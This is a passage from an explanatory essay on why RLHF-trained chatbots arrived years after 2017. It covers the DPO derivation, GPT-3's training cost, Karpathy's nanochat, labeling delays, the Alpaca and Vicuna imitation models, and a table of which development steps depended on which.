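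A weaker version of the explanation holds up better, which is that researchers also have to learn which old ideas are worth combining and what to apply them to. Schulman came to appreciate how much easier chat was to label only after his colleagues had spent a long time on instruction models. OpenAI had all the mathematics it needed by November 2022, but according to a Forbes report quoted by Willison (2025), it took up its shelved chatbot again only that month, after the alternatives had failed to catch on internally.

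### Comparisons without reinforcement learning

One important idea did come only after ChatGPT, and it made part of the original method optional. In May 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford University published *Direct Preference Optimization*. Its method, DPO, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

It starts from the formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Solving that formula for the reward gives

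r(x, y) = β log [π_best(y|x) / π_start(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is a problem, because computing Z(x) would require adding up every possible answer to the prompt. But the comparison formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the term cancels. That leaves a loss containing nothing but probabilities from the policy and the starting model:

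loss = −log σ(β log [π(y_w|x) / π_start(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_start(y_l|x)])

Here y_w is the answer the labeler preferred and y_l is the other one. Before training, the policy and the starting model are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69, the same as for a reward model that scores two answers equally. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer 1,000 times as probable and the other answer 1,000 times less probable. The difference inside σ is then 1.38. The policy in effect predicts that labelers will choose the preferred answer 80% of the time, and the loss falls to 0.22.

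Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on the Reddit comparisons that OpenAI had released with its 2020 summarizer. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than the posters' own about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Later research has found advantages in training a policy on its own fresh answers, as PPO does, so reinforcement learning may still be worth using. But it wasn't essential for good results from human feedback, as WebGPT and text-davinci-002 had already suggested.

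Everything needed to derive DPO was available in 2017. If someone had derived it then, OpenAI could have avoided the damage that the shared value network did in 2019, and much of the debugging. But Ziegler and colleagues would still have had GPT-2 and labelers who favored copied sentences, and DPO would have trained GPT-2 to satisfy those labelers. DPO's inventors also knew from ChatGPT that RLHF was worth simplifying, which nobody knew in 2017.

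### Waiting for GPT-3

If weak models caused the delay, the method should have started to work soon after a strong enough model appeared. How much of the delay weak models can explain depends on which model was the first to be strong enough.

| Period | Approximate length | OpenAI's best base model |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 to May 2020 | 35 months | None at first, then GPT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) |
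| May 2020 to early 2022 | 20 months | GPT-3 |
| Early 2022 to November 2022 | 10 months | GPT-3.5 |

No general language model with GPT-3's abilities existed during the first period. If GPT-3 was good enough for a successful chatbot, waiting for models explains at most 35 of the 65 months. If a successful chatbot required GPT-3.5, the wait explains about 55. OpenAI never released a dedicated chat model built on the original GPT-3, so there is no direct evidence of how the public would have received one. The experiments that varied model size broadly support the view that models held the method back, since larger models mostly gained more from the same labels or lost less.

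The method was delayed partly because people were not yet convinced of the models' potential. Schulman told Patel that when OpenAI finished GPT-2, he already thought scaling up pretraining was a good idea but "wasn't completely sold" on it revolutionizing everything. He moved his team to language models only after GPT-3, and that team later built WebGPT and ChatGPT.

GPT-3's ability changed Schulman's mind, so the effect of his doubts is hard to separate from the effect of weaker models. Not everyone at OpenAI shared those doubts, since Ziegler's group was applying RLHF to GPT-2 in 2019. Schulman's hesitation can explain why his own team started late, but not why Ziegler's group got summaries that were copied from the source text.

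The belief that a larger model would be worth its cost mattered more to the creation of GPT-3 itself. OpenAI trained it on V100 chips, which Nvidia had introduced in 2017. A V100 can perform at most about 125 trillion of the relevant calculations per second. At 30% of that rate, GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days of training would take about 97,000 chip-days, or a little over three months on 1,000 chips. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $4.7 million. So a company could have bought the hardware well before 2020, but had little reason to expect the result to justify the cost. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published measurements showing that prediction error fell smoothly as models, data and computing grew, which made the spending easier to defend.

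With later knowledge, training a model as capable as GPT-3 would have taken less computing. In February 2023, Meta reported that its 13-billion-parameter LLaMA outscored GPT-3 on most tests. Meta had trained this smaller model on over three times as much text, using only about a quarter of the computing that GPT-3 needed.

This lends some support to Schulman's remark that a few people with full hindsight could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. According to the website TeamDay, he pointed to nanoGPT, a program one person wrote and ran on one machine. But nanoGPT reproduces GPT-2, which is far weaker than GPT-3.5. On the assumptions above, even a quarter of GPT-3's training would have cost over $1 million, not counting failed runs or the work of collecting a trillion tokens of clean text. In a second summary of the interview, TeamDay concludes that the barrier was "insight,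 not resources", but this interpretation goes further than Schulman did.

### A chatbot for $100

A model much smaller than GPT-3 can be trained to behave like a chatbot. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that train a small language model from scratch and turn it into a chatbot. Karpathy (2025) put the cost of training the basic version at about $100, for four hours on eight rented chips. The model has about 561 million parameters (Willison, 2025), fewer than the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI used in 2019. The training data Willison lists are web text, conversations, and test-style questions with answers, with no human comparisons of the model's replies.

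The scores below are Karpathy's. The second column shows results after a first round of training on conversations and questions, and the third after supervised fine-tuning.

| Test | After first round | After fine-tuning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, simple science questions | 35.6% | 38.8% | 25% |
| ARC-Challenge, harder science questions | 28.8% | 28.1% | 25% |
| MMLU, questions from many school and university subjects | 31.1% | 31.5% | 25% |
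| GSM8K, grade-school arithmetic problems | 2.5% | 4.6% | About 0% |
| HumanEval, short programming tasks | 6.7% | 8.5% | About 0% |

Reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems with checkable answers raised the model's GSM8K score to 7.6%. Karpathy compares chatting with the model to "talking to a kindergartener". When Willison asked a copy of it to talk about dogs, its fluent reply was written as if by a veterinarian who had worked with over 1,000 dogs. A version with 1.9 billion parameters, which cost about $800 to train, does better than GPT-2 on Karpathy's measure but still makes many mistakes and invents facts.

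OpenAI could therefore probably have taught GPT-2 to hold a conversation in 2019, given suitable conversations to train it on. The model would have been pleasant to talk to, but most of its answers would have been wrong. This suggests that the method was held back by models that lacked the knowledge and skill to give answers worth reading.

But nanochat is a poor guide to what anyone could have done in 2019, because all of it relies on later work. The conversations come from SmolTalk, a public collection written largely by much bigger chat models. Even the web text was selected by a filter trained on a chat model's ratings of educational value. By March 2026, according to the updated description of *nanochat*, contributors had cut the time needed to match GPT-2 to about two hours, at a cost of $48, compared with about $43,000 for the original in 2019. In the project's record of its fastest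 runs, switching to a newer dataset cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Better hardware explains some of the savings since 2019, and so do training methods and data that nobody had then.

### How long did labeling take to fix?

If labeling was the obstacle, better labels should have helped even with the same base model, and progress should have come only after laboratories learned to collect them. Nobody ran the cleanest test, which would have been to retrain GPT-2 on summaries judged by the 2020 labelers.

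The dates suggest that labeling caused OpenAI a fairly short delay. Its researchers distrusted their labels in September 2019 but had labels they could rely on by September 2020, with one of the same suppliers. Labeling can account for at most those twelve months, because the researchers also changed the models and the algorithm during the same period. Anthropic's assistants improved with much lower agreement, so a laboratory didn't need labels of OpenAI's standard to make progress.

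Labeling may have caused a longer delay if OpenAI had to relearn what to ask of labelers for each new kind of task. InstructGPT did need new screening tests for labelers, and their instructions kept changing. But OpenAI could hardly have learned to judge answers to open-ended requests from GPT-2's attempts, because few of them would have been worth judging.

Weak models also make labeling harder. Schulman told Patel that with enough data you might get a weaker model to do almost anything, though possibly with a lot of effort for each skill, whereas a stronger model may do the right thing without any. OpenAI's experience fits this. It collected about 65,000 comparisons to teach its 2020 models one task, while about 30 examples were enough to stop early versions of ChatGPT from claiming to have sent emails. The tasks differ too much to calculate how many labels a stronger model saves, but some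 of what looked like a shortage of good labels in 2019 may have been due to GPT-2's weakness.

Better feedback kept improving the models after they were already good. In the same interview, Patel mentioned that the GPT-4 of May 2024 had an Elo rating about 100 points above the original's, which means that people would prefer it to the original about 64% of the time. Schulman attributed most of the gain to post-training, which covers all the stages after pretraining. He mentioned better and more plentiful data, further rounds of releasing models and collecting feedback, and changes in what annotators record. These gains suggest that labeling has a large effect on how good an assistant becomes. They are weaker evidence that labeling determined when the first good assistant could appear, because they improved a product that already worked.

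### Chatbots with borrowed answers

In March 2023, two university groups built chatbots with almost no human feedback of their own. Both started from LLaMA.

To train Alpaca, researchers at Stanford gave text-davinci-003 175 tasks written by people and had it produce 52,000 more, with answers, for less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these examples cost less than $100. Five of the researchers then compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89.

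A team based mainly at American universities trained Vicuna on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost about $300. GPT-4 scored Vicuna's answers at more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, in a test that the developers called non-scientific.

Both groups took their example answers from models that OpenAI had trained with PPO on human rankings. They inherited the effects of that feedback without paying people to rank answers, which is why comparisons and reinforcement learning appeared unnecessary. This approach wasn't available in 2019 because no such models existed yet.

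Models trained to copy ChatGPT were also weaker than they looked. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge and skill, fine-tuning closed little or none of the gap between the open models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the copied answers covered well. Using a better base model helped much more than adding imitation data.

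LIMA is better evidence that a strong base model can do without comparisons, because people wrote nearly all of its example answers. But its developers knew from existing chatbots what style of answer to aim for.

Soon after ChatGPT's release, Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, defended his work on RLHF against the criticism that it had done more harm than good. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he wrote that imitation "works nearly as well" and that RLHF was not yet very important commercially. A commenter objected that RLHF was about the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but ChatGPT also had a newer base model, conversations in its training data and a free website.

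The original claim also seems somewhat too strong. Labelers clearly preferred InstructGPT to its supervised version, although differences in the prompts may explain part of that preference. Christiano also had a reason to play down the method's commercial effect, because critics blamed the method for speeding up a race between AI companies.

Another comment on the post argues that somebody else would have built something like ChatGPT anyway. The commenter thinks Schulman turned to language models because of GPT-3's success and would have done so even without RLHF, and would then have found this method or "something else equally good". The commenter adds that most follow-up techniques to RLHF didn't work that well with GPT-3. If both points are right, the strength of the base model mattered more than the choice of training method. These are one person's recollections and guesses, but Schulman's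 own account supports the part about his turn to language models.

### What had to wait for what

Some steps depended on earlier results, while others could have gone ahead at any time after 2017.

| Step | What it required | Earliest practical start |
|---|---|---|
| Develop the comparison loss, KL penalty and PPO | Small models or games to test them on | 2017 |
| Train labelers and draft instructions | Texts to practice on, including ones by people | 2017 |
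| Write example answers and conversations | Only people | 2017 |
| Compare a model's answers to open-ended requests | A base model that sometimes answers well | 2020 |
| Collect plain instructions from customers | An early model that follows instructions | January 2021 |
| Correct the faults of a trained policy | The finished policy, then new comparisons | After each round of training |

Example answers were the easiest part to prepare in advance. In the 2021 project on novels, labelers took 6.5 minutes to write an example summary. At that rate, InstructGPT's roughly 13,000 example answers would have taken about 1,400 hours, or one week for 40 people. InstructGPT's answers covered many more subjects and may have taken longer, but they would hardly have taken years.

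The comparisons had to wait for GPT-3, and customers' plain instructions had to wait for the early version of InstructGPT.

If a laboratory had prepared its software, labelers and example answers before GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, it might have had a general assistant by the end of that year, about 12 months before InstructGPT became the default. This estimate assumes four rounds of comparisons, which would have taken about three months at the pace of the 2020 summarization project, and another three months for mistakes. The assistant would have lacked the customer requests that InstructGPT learned from, and it would have made things up more often than ChatGPT. The laboratory would also have had to hire the labelers and pay for the answers before seeing a model that could use them.
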